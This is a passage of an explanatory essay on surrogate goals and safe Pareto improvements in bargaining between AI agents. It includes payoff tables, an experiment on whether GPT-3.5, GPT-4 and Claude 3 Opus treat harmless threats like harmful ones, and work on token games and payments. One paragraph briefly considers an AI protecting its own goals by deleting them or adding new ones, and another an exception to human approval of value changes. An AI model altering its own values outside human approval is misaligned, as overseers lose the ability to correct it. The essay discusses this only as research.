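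The agent must also care enough about the surrogate goal. If it would give in less often to a threat to burn money, Alice would choose advertisements. If it gives in equally often, she is indifferent and might still choose advertisements. Bob could break the tie by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his business. However, the agent would then also give in less often to a threatener who has overlooked the surrogate goal, and more of those threats would end in real harm.

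Another way to break the tie is to give Alice a discount. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a target could concede as often to a slightly cheaper surrogate threat as to the original one, which would compensate the threatener for the risk that the surrogate goal isn't genuine. If Bob's agent concedes as often to a threat to burn $90 as to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, Alice expects $160 − $54 = $106 from threatening to burn money and $100 from threatening advertisements. This 10 percent discount makes up for only about one percentage point of doubt. If she thought the original threat had a 40 percent chance of success, she would still choose it if she put the surrogate threat's chance below about 38.8 percent.

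An agent that cares more about the surrogate goal than the original one may still be unsafe, because a threatener who wants to make a stronger threat could threaten both. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that the threatener can strengthen the threat by making a bigger sphere instead. A threat to burn money can be strengthened in the same way, as long as Alice has more money to burn.

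The surrogate threat should also cost Alice about as much as the original, a property Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. If the surrogate threat is cheaper, Bob will attract more extortion. If adopting the surrogate goal makes threats less profitable, threateners may discourage such changes by punishing the target through something it really cares about. A platinum sphere of the size in the example would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so most extorters couldn't afford to make one, and a change in mining technology could alter its price. Burning $100 always costs as much as $100 of advertisements, at least in money.

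The match may fail once other harms to the threatener are included. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener who privately knows how much carrying out each threat would hurt her, through lost reputation or third parties' reactions. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information among the main obstacles to surrogate goals.

Suppose that Bob's agent gives in 25 percent of the time and that Alice might be either of two people. Shameless Alice loses only the $100 she spends on the advertisements. Respectable Alice loses another $100 because her customers disapprove of them, but nobody would mind if she burned money. Shameless Alice expects $100 − $75 = $25 from threatening to run the advertisements, so she threatens, while Respectable Alice expects $100 − $150 = −$50 and doesn't.

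If Bob's agent treats burning $100 as equivalent to the advertisements, shameless Alice is willing to switch. But respectable Alice, who would not have threatened Bob before, now will, because she can gain $25 by threatening to burn $100. If his agent requires $150 instead, respectable Alice makes no threat, but shameless Alice goes back to advertisements. No single amount both gets shameless Alice to switch and keeps respectable Alice from making a threat.

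Finally, the surrogate goal should not affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money preventing other people's banknotes from burning. Baumann's sphere is so specific that it would rarely matter outside a threat. A more elegant solution is a dormant goal, which the agent cares about only when somebody thwarts it to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann expects to be difficult.

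### The experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios. People checked each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a company with a bad reputation wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In one version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in another, to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the models were supposed to ignore.

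The researchers first had to get the models to respond usefully to ordinary threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial because such a model already treats both kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to act rationally on the user's behalf, give in to highly effective threats, and ignore silly or empty ones.

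They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **A single prompt.** The model received an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user, and examples that showed which threats counted.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained a model further on sample answers, so that its responses to threats to burn money would match its usual responses to ordinary threats.
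- **Three separate steps.** One prompt asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second prompt rewrote it as an ordinary threat of equal cost. A third prompt asked for a response to the rewritten scenario.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method hides the surrogate goal from the model that makes the decision. A model shown a threat to burn money may infer that the threat can't hurt its user and become less likely to give in. In the last step, the model receives only the rewritten threat, so if detection and translation are perfect, it will respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

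The simplest fine-tuning method paired each threat to burn money with the model's own answer to the corresponding ordinary threat. The training answers therefore discussed rumours or advertisements when the question was about burning money. This worked surprisingly well, although the researchers had expected that the mismatch might confuse the model. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

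The tested models are old. The fine-tuning took place in April 2024 on a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models might follow a single prompt much more reliably, so the gap between the methods may have narrowed.

#### Matching the responses

For each scenario, let *p* be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *p*′ the probability that the modified model gives in to the threat to burn money. The main measure was the average of (*p*′ − *p*)² across scenarios. A modified model that gave in to every threat to burn money half the time might match the original model's overall rate, but it would score badly if the original gave in to some threats and refused others.

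The researchers estimated the probabilities from 20 answers per scenario, so the estimates contain some random error. If two models each have a 50% chance of giving in, the squared difference between their observed rates will average 0.025, the same as for a real gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is small.

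Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step method. The single prompt did much worse. For scale, an average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points in the chance of giving in.

The top two methods are hard to compare because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. The three-step method worked poorly on that model, which often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on only about 30 scenarios that were not in the training data. The poor result for the single prompt is better supported because it held across the models tested.

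#### Side effects

Bob's agent should behave as before whenever nobody is threatening to burn money. Fine-tuning and the three-step method did not detectably change how models responded to ordinary threats, and neither generally made models more likely to give in to pointless ones. The single prompt considerably changed responses to ordinary threats and had inconsistent effects on responses to pointless ones.

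The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The table gives the approximate change in the chance that a model would act to save the money:

| Method | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | a little over 5 points |
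| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Single prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | more than 10 points |

The fine-tuned model was therefore best at copying the right response to a threat but worse at preserving its other behaviour. The three-step method preserves other behaviour better because, when it detects no surrogate threat, it passes the scenario unchanged to the original model. Its errors come mainly from mistakes in detecting these threats.

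On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. The single prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. It also lowered some models' scores on a test of truthfulness. To check whether the models' attitudes had changed, the researchers asked if they agreed with statements about power, wealth and similar subjects. The answers changed little, but refusals left only 197 of about 2,200 statements usable.

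The researchers favour the three-step method. Their results show that a language model can treat a harmless threat almost exactly like a harmful one, as Bob needs his agent to do. The results do not show that Alice would change her threat in response, because no threatener took part in the experiment. Nobody had to notice the surrogate goal, check that it was genuine or decide which threat to make. The two threats also had equal costs in the scenarios, which avoids the problem of respectable Alice.

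Each scenario allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. Real targets have other options, which may be harder to translate into responses to surrogate threats. If Bob would normally answer negative advertisements with positive ones, it isn't clear what his agent should do when Alice threatens to burn money instead. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

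### Would Bob bargain differently?

Bob's losses fall only if his agent gives in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal. The game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík doubts that this condition will hold once people know such goals are in use, an objection the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses in its agenda.

In Kovařík's example, a merchant sends caravans through bandit country. If the bandits carry real weapons, the merchant's payoff is 3 when a caravan gives in and −2 when it resists, so the caravan should give in. If the caravans promise to treat water pistols like real guns, and the bandits switch to water pistols, the payoff is 4 when a caravan gives in and 9 when it resists. If more than half of the bandits have switched, the merchant does better by sending caravans that always resist.

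The merchant doesn't have to break the promise openly, because a caravan that always resists does treat water pistols and real guns alike. If merchants with stubborn caravans make more money, stubbornness will spread without anyone having to plan it. Bandits who see this coming may go back to real guns so that merchants have a reason to give in, but if the merchants have already switched to stubborn caravans, people will get shot.

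One answer is for the merchant to make a stronger commitment, that the caravan will respond as it would have in a world with only real guns, as well as treating the two weapons alike. Bandits should switch to water pistols only if they get this stronger commitment. Kovařík accepts that it would solve the problem but doesn't see how people could make it, since a world without surrogate goals might have developed quite differently. It may be more realistic for advanced AI systems.

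Oesterheld agrees that the problem is real but thinks it can be managed in some settings. For example, two people could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to how well they do in the harmless version of the dispute. A lawyer who loses money whenever the other side fires a water pistol has good reason to ignore a client's instruction never to give in. The clients could still cheat by hiring more aggressive lawyers than usual, though they might find it hard to tell how aggressive a lawyer is.

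The problem is worse over long periods. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Oesterheld as saying that someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it. An agent that immediately changes its own goals has less opportunity to do this, because the new goals guide all its later decisions.

The three-step method solves part of this problem. The model that responds to the rewritten threat isn't told that Bob is safe, so his safety can't make it bolder. But Bob knows he is safe, and he chooses the model and writes its instructions. In the experiment, the model was instructed to give in to highly effective threats. Bob could delete that instruction, and his agent would still treat both threats alike. To reassure Alice, he would have to show that he had chosen the instructions as if the advertisements were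 still the only possible threat.

Kovařík also raises some smaller difficulties. An agent that fears water pistols might waste its owner's resources campaigning for a ban on them. A dormant goal would help prevent this. In repeated dealings, a party might also reject a harmless substitute to look tough or to hold out for a better arrangement. Kovařík concludes that whether surrogate goals work depends heavily on the setting.

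### Better than what?

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. In the table, Bob gains from the substitution whenever his agent might refuse, and Alice loses nothing. This is true whether the agent gives in 10 or 90 percent of the time.

The guarantee compares the agent's behaviour with and without the substitution. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarizes a gap that Oesterheld pointed out in this justification. Even if the surrogate goal improves every default way of bargaining, Bob may have better options that the guarantee doesn't cover.

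Suppose Bob could instead commit his agent to refusing all threats. If Alice saw the commitment in time, she would leave him alone and he would lose nothing, whereas the surrogate goal with a 40 percent chance of giving in would cost him $120 on average. If Alice missed the commitment and carried out her threat, he would lose $500. Refusal is therefore better for Bob if the chance of this is below 24 percent. Proving that the surrogate goal beats his agent's default behaviour doesn't establish which of these two options is better for him.

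One response is to look for changes that improve on any program a party might otherwise use, not just on a particular default, as renegotiation programs attempt to do. Another is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and then let his agent decide whether to commit to refusing threats, so that he no longer has to choose between the surrogate goal and refusal. If the agent does commit and Alice burns her money anyway, Bob loses nothing instead of $500.

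### Why the surrogate goal may have to come first

Splitting the decision works only if Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal first and then lets the agent decide how to respond to threats. Suppose Bob instead chooses the response himself, already planning to give the agent that goal. He knows that Alice will soon be threatening to burn money, which would not harm him, so he can safely commit to refusing. If Alice learns why he did this, she has no reason to accept the substitution. If Bob adopts the surrogate goal first, the agent counts burned money as a $500 loss and has as much reason for caution as Bob had before.

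For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It doesn't treat this as settled, partly because it's unclear what a threatener would require. Alice might be satisfied if Bob's agent behaves the same whether or not she accepts the substitution. Or she might insist that it behave as it would have if Bob had known in advance that she would not accept. If Bob became bolder because he expected her to accept, he could pass the first test but fail the second. If threateners insist on the second test, it matters more that agents adopt surrogate goals first.

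Baumann gives another reason for adopting the surrogate goal early. A firm commitment to refuse may provoke threateners into punishing the target. If the target already has a surrogate goal, they might direct the punishment at the surrogate goal instead.

An early mistake could therefore rule out surrogate goals later. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes a narrow exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted. It thinks this would add very little risk of the AI acquiring bad values, but the developers would have to prevent the AI from using the exception to justify other changes.

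The agent must also keep the surrogate goal after adopting it. An agent that truly hates the platinum sphere has a reason to protect itself from threats to make one, either by deleting the goal or by adding a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, considered this a reason the idea would fail. Baumann thinks the agent could avoid the problem by also caring about keeping its new goals, but acknowledges it isn't clear how to build such a commitment.

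### When both sides claim 60 percent

Alpha and Beta each claim 60 of the 100 units, and both get nothing if their claims total more than 100. Suppose Alpha's developers give it a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about Beta burning money as about Beta spending the same money to harm Alpha. Beta hasn't threatened to harm Alpha, so the surrogate goal has no threat to deflect. Both agents still claim 60 units and get nothing.

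Alice will swap her advertisements for anything that puts the same pressure on Bob's agent at the same cost. But Beta claims 60 units because it wants them. Alpha's developers could make Alpha care about a platinum sphere as much as it cares about the 20 units that both sides claim, but Beta would have no use for the sphere. Similarly, the bandits might exchange their guns for water pistols, but they won't accept worthless goods in place of the merchant's cargo.

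When the claims collide, each side loses the 40 units it could have had by accepting the other's claim. Neither side chose this loss as a way to hurt the other, and Beta can't replace it by burning some money, because the two would still have to decide who gets the 100 units. Any harmless substitute for the collision would have to settle that question, and Alpha can't bind Beta to a division just by changing its own goals.

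The three-step method would make no difference to this dispute. Its first prompt is used to detect coercive threats to burn money, and two claims to the same resource don't involve one. The original model would receive the scenario unchanged, and Alpha would still insist on 60 units. None of the 101 test scenarios involved this kind of conflict.

A collision that leads to war is more complicated because the damage may have several causes. If Beta fights to capture the 100 units, a harmless fight is no substitute unless both sides have agreed to honour its result. If Beta also destroys Alpha's property just to punish it for refusing, that damage comes from carrying out a threat, and a surrogate goal might deflect it. Suppose the war leaves Alpha at −100, and 70 of that is punishment. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would leave Alpha at −30, but Alpha would still have fought a war over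 the 100 units because the two sides' claims would still add up to 120.

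## Two countries and one oil field

Alpha can't make its collision with Beta harmless just by changing its own goals, but if both sides change how they bargain, they can agree beforehand on what a collision will lead to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a desert. Neither cared about the desert until geologists found oil there. Now each wants to annex it, and if both insist, they may go to war.

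### The Demand Game

Each country decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country that refrains gives up the desert but can defend its own territory. An unarmed country that demands the desert sends only its leader. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia refrains, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
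|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland refrains, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a country a better outcome whatever the other side does. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. Against an armed neighbour, an unarmed country gets −5, while an armed one gets at least −3. Against an unarmed neighbour, an armed country gets 5, while an unarmed one gets at most 2. Both countries will therefore arm, which leaves only the four cells at the top left.

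Those four cells are a game of Chicken, with the same pattern of equilibria as the 60/40 game. To find the one in which both countries choose at random, suppose that Bobbesia demands the desert with probability *q*. Demanding is then worth

−3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 5*q*

to Aliceland, and refraining is worth 1 − *q*. These are equal when *q* is 1/4. If both countries demand the desert a quarter of the time, they go to war 1/16 of the time, and each averages 3/4.

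The two countries would do better by agreeing that both will refrain, which gives each of them 1. But if Aliceland sees only a 10 percent chance that Bobbesia will demand the desert, it expects 1.5 from demanding the desert itself and turns the agreement down. If Bobbesia is equally optimistic, both will demand the desert and get −3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that players may exaggerate their optimism to get better terms, so asking them what they expect doesn't help much. Theory can't supply a forecast that both would accept, either. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) write that the problem of working out which equilibrium players will reach is unsolved and probably unsolvable.

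### Sending leaders instead of armies

In the story, each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts whose judgment it trusts more than its own. By default, it tells the commission to do whatever is best for the country and perhaps pays it a fee that rises with the country's payoff. The parliaments don't know what demands the commissions will make.

They can still improve on the default by giving the commissions two new instructions. The commissions may choose only between the two unarmed actions, and they must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were war. A parliament can enforce the second instruction by paying its commission the same fee for a clash that it would have paid for a war.

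| | Default, with armies | New score for the commissions | New payoff for the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' scores are the same as the default payoffs, so the commissions have the same reasons as before to demand the desert or refrain. If each would have demanded it a quarter of the time, they still clash 1/16 of the time, but a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. This raises each country's average payoff from 3/4 to 1. The optimistic Aliceland, which rejected the compromise, can accept this change because it still expects to get the whole desert 90 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.9.

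The score of −3 is essential. If the commissions instead scored a clash by its real outcome for their countries, demanding would earn them 1 rather than 0 against a demand, and 2 rather than 1 against restraint. Both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. That would prevent war, but each country would lose out whenever the other would otherwise have given way.

### What makes the improvement safe

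Write *G* for the original game and *G*′ for the one that the representatives play under their new instructions. In *G*′ they may have fewer actions to choose from and different payoffs. Π(*G*) is the outcome they would reach in *G*, and *u* lists what each outcome is worth to the original players. *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, on *G* if

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*))

for every player with certainty. It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. The comparison always uses the original players' payoffs, never the representatives' scores.

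The players need some idea of how Π behaves across different games, but they don't need to know Π itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action doesn't change what they do. They also assume that representatives play two games alike if the games have the same structure and no dominated actions.

Two games are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure, if their actions can be matched one-to-one so that each player's payoff *v* in one game becomes *mv* + *b* in the other. For each player, *m* must be positive, and *m* and *b* must be the same for every outcome. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers, but a player who compares gambles by expected utility will still rank them in the same order.

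The two assumptions together imply that the new instructions are an SPI. Because the representatives ignore dominated actions, they play the full Demand Game as if it had only its four armed cells. Those cells have the same structure as the commissions' new game, so the commissions will make an unarmed demand whenever they would have made an armed one. The countries get the same payoffs as before in three of the four cases and do better in the fourth.

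Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining that every representative has a rule book with one page for each possible structure. To play a game, a representative crosses out the dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows its advice. Representatives like this satisfy both assumptions, even if the parliaments don't know what advice the book contains.

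Human commissions may not work this way. Schelling showed that people often coordinate through names and context, and a commission might be bolder with a leader than with an army even when the fees are identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. But then two games with different contexts may no longer count as alike, and the argument applies to fewer cases. The assumption about dominated actions can also fail if the representatives can make their own commitments or expect to meet again. An action that gains nothing in a single round may still help as the first move in a longer contest.

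### Why both countries must take part

Aliceland can't safely give the new instructions alone. If its commission will be unarmed whatever happens, Bobbesia can get 5 by telling its own commission to arm, which leaves Aliceland with −5. Each country's instructions must therefore depend on the other's. Aliceland can tell its commission to play the unarmed version if Bobbesia has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army.

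Suppose Aliceland has given this instruction. If Bobbesia gives any other, it faces an armed demand and can get at most 0. If it gives the matching one, it does at least as well as it would have by default. The matching instructions are therefore an equilibrium as long as each country expected at least 0 from the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that any SPI can arise in equilibrium, provided that the default gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. This equilibrium is only one of many, so it is harder to say whether both sides would really agree.

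If each commission were instructed to cooperate only if the other would, they could get stuck, each needing to predict the other's decision before making its own. They can avoid this by comparing the texts of their instructions. Real parties could write contracts that refer to each other, or sign a joint contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

A surrogate goal is also an SPI, but Bob can adopt one by himself. Alice keeps her own goals and can still choose any action. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player's representative gets new actions or payoffs. In their main example, two robots share a resource. The first robot's owner can't stop it from being tempted to steal, so the second robot guards the resource closely, which slows both down. The robots also have to decide which of two projects to work on, and their owners disagree.

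The payoffs below are for the owners, with the first robot's owner first:

| What the robots work on | Default: stealing and tight control | After the first owner's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Both on project 1** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **First on 1, second on 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **First on 2, second on 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Both on project 2** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

The first owner commits its robot not to steal, and tells it to value the four new outcomes at 2, 1, 1 and 4, the same values it gave the old ones. The second robot no longer has a reason to guard the resource, and each of its payoffs is 1 higher than before. The dispute over projects therefore keeps the same structure, and both owners do better however the robots resolve it.

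The first owner could try to collect 5 by committing its robot to project 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may be determined to resist such tactics, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation, but has no reason to resist a change that benefits it too.

The Demand Game has no unilateral SPI. Bobbesia's commission prefers to be armed whatever Aliceland does, so Aliceland gets −5 if it disarms alone. If Aliceland stays armed, it can rule out war by itself only by giving up its demand, and it would then sometimes lose the desert. In the advertising dispute, Bob could act alone because burning the money cost Alice exactly as much as buying the advertisements, so only his side of the outcome had to change. In the Demand Game, both armies must stay at home for a war to become a harmless clash.

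### Token games

A promise to pay commissions for a war that never happened can be hard to make credible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that the other side would need to see how a representative makes its decisions to be sure that the representative treats a harmless clash as a disaster. This may be impossible if the people deciding are the ones who have to live with the result, because they know that the clash is harmless.

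Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for SPIs in which the players keep their own payoffs. The players first play a token game in which each privately writes down a move, and then they reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have already committed to a course of action in the real game for each combination of moves. An outsider can check afterwards whether they kept their commitments.

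Their example is a dispute between two countries over a newly ice-free sea passage. By default, each claims the disputed part of the passage, either with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. In the table, "firm" stands for sending the navy:

| | Default | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both firm** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |
| **Only the first firm** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second firm** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
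| **Neither firm** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2, so the structure is the same and nobody does worse. The improvement comes from options that the countries would normally avoid because a strictly better choice is always available. Each could claim the whole passage, including the other's established waters, either with its navy or only by announcement. If one country uses its navy and the other only announces its claim, their payoffs are 8 and −1. To produce the payoffs 5 and 2, they agree to a lottery that gives the first country the winning role two-thirds of the time.

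In this example, a clash must still carry a risk of real harm. When both countries choose the firm token, they toss a coin to decide whether to share the disputed waters, worth 2 to each, or fight over them, worth −10 to each. If they always shared after a clash, they would have less reason to avoid one, and the token game would no longer have the same structure. The commissions in the desert could receive a very bad score for a clash even though its actual outcome was harmless, but this is impossible when players keep their own payoffs.

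### When no token game can help

This restriction is severe. Suppose that after the players in a two-player game drop their dominated actions, two of the remaining outcomes have different payoffs and are both Pareto-optimal, even compared with every lottery over the outcomes of the full game. If the players keep their own payoffs and can't pay each other, no token game with the same structure is an SPI.

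To preserve the structure, a token game must turn each of a player's payoffs *v* into *mv* + *b*, using the same *m* and *b* for all of them. It must leave the payoffs at both Pareto-optimal outcomes unchanged, because raising either player's payoff there would lower the other's. These two outcomes must differ in both players' payoffs, since otherwise one would be a Pareto improvement on the other. For each player, *mv* + *b* therefore equals *v* at two different values of *v*. This requires *m* = 1 and *b* = 0, so every other payoff also stays the same, including the payoffs from a clash.

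Agreeing on a single outcome doesn't solve the players' problem either, because no outcome is at least as good for both players as each of two different Pareto-optimal outcomes. Burning money, or destroying some of one's own payoff, doesn't help here, although it allows a few more safe Pareto improvements in other games.

In the Demand Game, the outcomes 2, 0 and 0, 2 are both possible and Pareto-optimal. A token game would have to leave the payoffs of 2 and 0 unchanged for each country, so each would still lose 3 in a war. Alpha and Beta are in the same position, because 60, 40 and 40, 60 are both Pareto-optimal divisions of their 100 units. This obstacle will appear in most disputes over a fixed prize, where either side might plausibly get the larger share and nothing is left over to increase the smaller one.

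It disappears if the players have representatives with their own scores. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider token games, in which the representatives might be told to play as if the desert were at stake, while their countries carry out a better outcome whenever both representatives demand the desert. Alpha's and Beta's developers could do something similar before either AI locks in a demand. They could score a pair of 60 percent claims as a collision but divide the units equally. Players who can prove what they would have done by default can instead commit to replacing any wasteful result with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI then exists whenever an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal is possible.

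### Adding payments

Players who keep their own payoffs have more options if they can pay each other. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this with a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede:

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
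| **First swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver will never concede by default, because swerving always pays more. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, whereas the other outcomes produce at most 6. The drivers can therefore commit to a token game in which the second driver often concedes and the first pays compensation:

- If only the first driver chooses the "dare" token, the second concedes and the first pays 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3.
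- If only the second chooses it, the second still concedes but receives 5, which leaves them with 3 and 5.
- If neither chooses it, the payment is 4 and each ends up with 4.
- If both choose it, they use a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which is worth −2 to each.

Each payoff *v* is now 0.5*v* + 2.5. No payoff has fallen, and a clash now leads to a crash less than half the time.

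Payments matter here even though only one of the outcomes in play, the one worth 1 and 5, is Pareto-optimal in the full game. Without payments, the token game would have to leave that outcome's payoffs unchanged. The first driver's payoff of 1 lies between their best and worst payoffs, 5 and −9. A straight-line change in payoffs that keeps a middle value fixed and lowers no other value must leave every value unchanged, so the first driver could gain nothing. The second driver could gain, but only if the first were able to burn money. If the drivers can pay each other, the outcome can be improved for both, because its total of 6 is less than the 8 available.

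With payments, the outcomes that a token game can't change are those with the highest total payoff. If any of these can occur, an SPI exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player also has other possible payoffs. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, the payoff pairs (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) each add up to 6, so payments can't help. They can't help in the Demand Game either, since every outcome except war adds up to 2. The same is true of the contest between Alpha and Beta, because each could get either 60 or 40 when they divide all 100 units.

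### Selling the risk of a clash

For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose that the players always take an outcome with the highest total and give up the surplus whenever their tokens clash, so that a clash would still hurt them. Before playing, they would sell the right to that surplus, because they would gain nothing by giving it away.

In ordinary Chicken, a crash gives the drivers a total of −18 instead of 6. Here, they commit to avoid the crash if both choose the "dare" token, but to pay 24 to whoever holds the right to that payment, sharing the cost so that each ends up at −9. If the buyer of the right expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium where both randomize, it is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers sell it before choosing their tokens and split the price equally, so every payoff rises by 1/3. The game's structure stays the same, and their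 expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

For the desert, the right would pay 8 after a clash, which happens 1/16 of the time, so it would sell for 1/2. Each country's average would rise from 3/4 to 1, the same as with the unarmed commissions, and neither country would need a representative with different payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the arrangement as insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum now and pay out if things go badly.

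Such a sale makes a safe improvement possible in almost any game where some possible outcome is wasteful. However, it's safe only for the players, because the outside buyer is making an ordinary bet and needs some estimate of how likely a clash is. The buyer must also have no way to provoke a clash. The players must not make commitments before the sale, since these could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also must not draw conclusions about each other from the price, which a third party could keep secret until they have played. If nobody wants to bet, two separate pairs of players could swap their rights.

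The players may also be unable to pay if they lose the bet. Suppose a war between Alpha and Beta would leave each at −100. After a clash, they would divide the 100 units peacefully and then owe the buyer 300. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer any amount, but two AIs that have only the 100 units could not pay the 300. If both knew this, neither would have much reason to fear a clash.

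### How often SPIs exist in random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often each method works. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table shows how often an SPI existed and the mean gain in the players' combined payoff, on the assumption that all the outcomes in play were equally likely:

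| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Representatives with new payoffs | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Representatives with new payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

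Token games with payments do far better than every other method. But in 33 percent of all games, or 71 percent of those where this method worked, only one player could gain from it. The other would lose nothing but would have no reason of its own to make the effort.

The method used for the desert, giving representatives new payoffs, rarely works in random games. It requires a second set of outcomes that matches the ones in play but is better for the players, and few random games have one. The Demand Game has one because its inventors put it there.

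These percentages probably overstate how much payments would help in disputes over a fixed prize. When payoffs are random, two outcomes almost never have the same total, so at most one outcome in play has the highest total. But when two sides divide a fixed amount, many outcomes share the highest total, which is when payments fail. The experiment shows that SPIs exist beyond a few textbook games, but not how common they are in real bargaining.

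Where several SPIs exist, the players also have to choose one. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that Aliceland and Bobbesia could replace war either with the 1, 1 outcome or with one in which Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Each country would then favour a different SPI. Payments make more improvements possible, but they also give the players more to disagree about. In the random games, the players had conflicting favourites in 18 percent of the games where token games with payments worked, compared with about 3 percent of those where representatives with new payoffs did.

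A country can avoid this second dispute by accepting whichever SPI the other proposes, since every SPI leaves it at least as well off as the default would. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni sees a similar advantage in SPIs generally, which can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair.

### The same obstacle in a threat

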